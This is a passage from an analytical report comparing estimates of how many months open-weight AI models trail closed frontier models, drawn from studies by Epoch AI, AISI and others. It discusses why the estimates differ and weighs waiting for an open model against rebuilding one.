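|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | combined capability index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, September 2026 | judging furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
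| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026 | cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | agentic tasks | 4.8 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The four-month figure is therefore at the low end. The difference between public and private benchmarks is most worrying for anyone who plans to wait, because developers can train for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models* suggests the lag on real work is probably longer still. However, people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for the open models, and faulty hosting can lower those models' scores.

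Researchers also disagree about whether open models' lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era of AI development. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The lag AISI measures in cyber capabilities was once 6 to 10 months and has since narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of the average overall lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

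Much of this disagreement comes from how each study defines catching up. *How far behind are open models* sets score thresholds on each benchmark and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. By that method, R1 passed thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview had first passed them. Cloutier and colleagues count the months until an open model's combined score matches that of the era's first closed model, again o1-preview. An updated version of R1 did so after 8.5 months.

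These lags all start from a closed model's release, so they understate the lag behind a flagship that its developer keeps in-house. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. An outsider estimating the lag behind an internal model would have to add a similar delay, without knowing when the model was finished or how good it was.

Waiting can also produce a small model with the old flagship's abilities, which enlarging a model cannot do. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the frontier within a year. Qwen3.8-27B went further, beating the withheld Qwen3.7-Max on most benchmarks one generation later.

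A rebuilding project also takes time. Lengthening Glimmer takes a month on 256 GPUs, and the trial runs, data preparation and post-training could easily stretch that to half a year. Someone who started such a project in April 2026 to match the first Muse Spark might have finished just as Meta published the weights of a later version. Meta never released Behemoth's weights, but newer open models from other developers have made Behemoth largely irrelevant.

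The next wait may be longer. EconoTimes reports that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from 6 months to 12 or more. A more basic problem, according to Interconnects, is that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones. This counts against rebuilding at least as much as against waiting, since the developer will probably have replaced the flagship by the time the rebuild is done.
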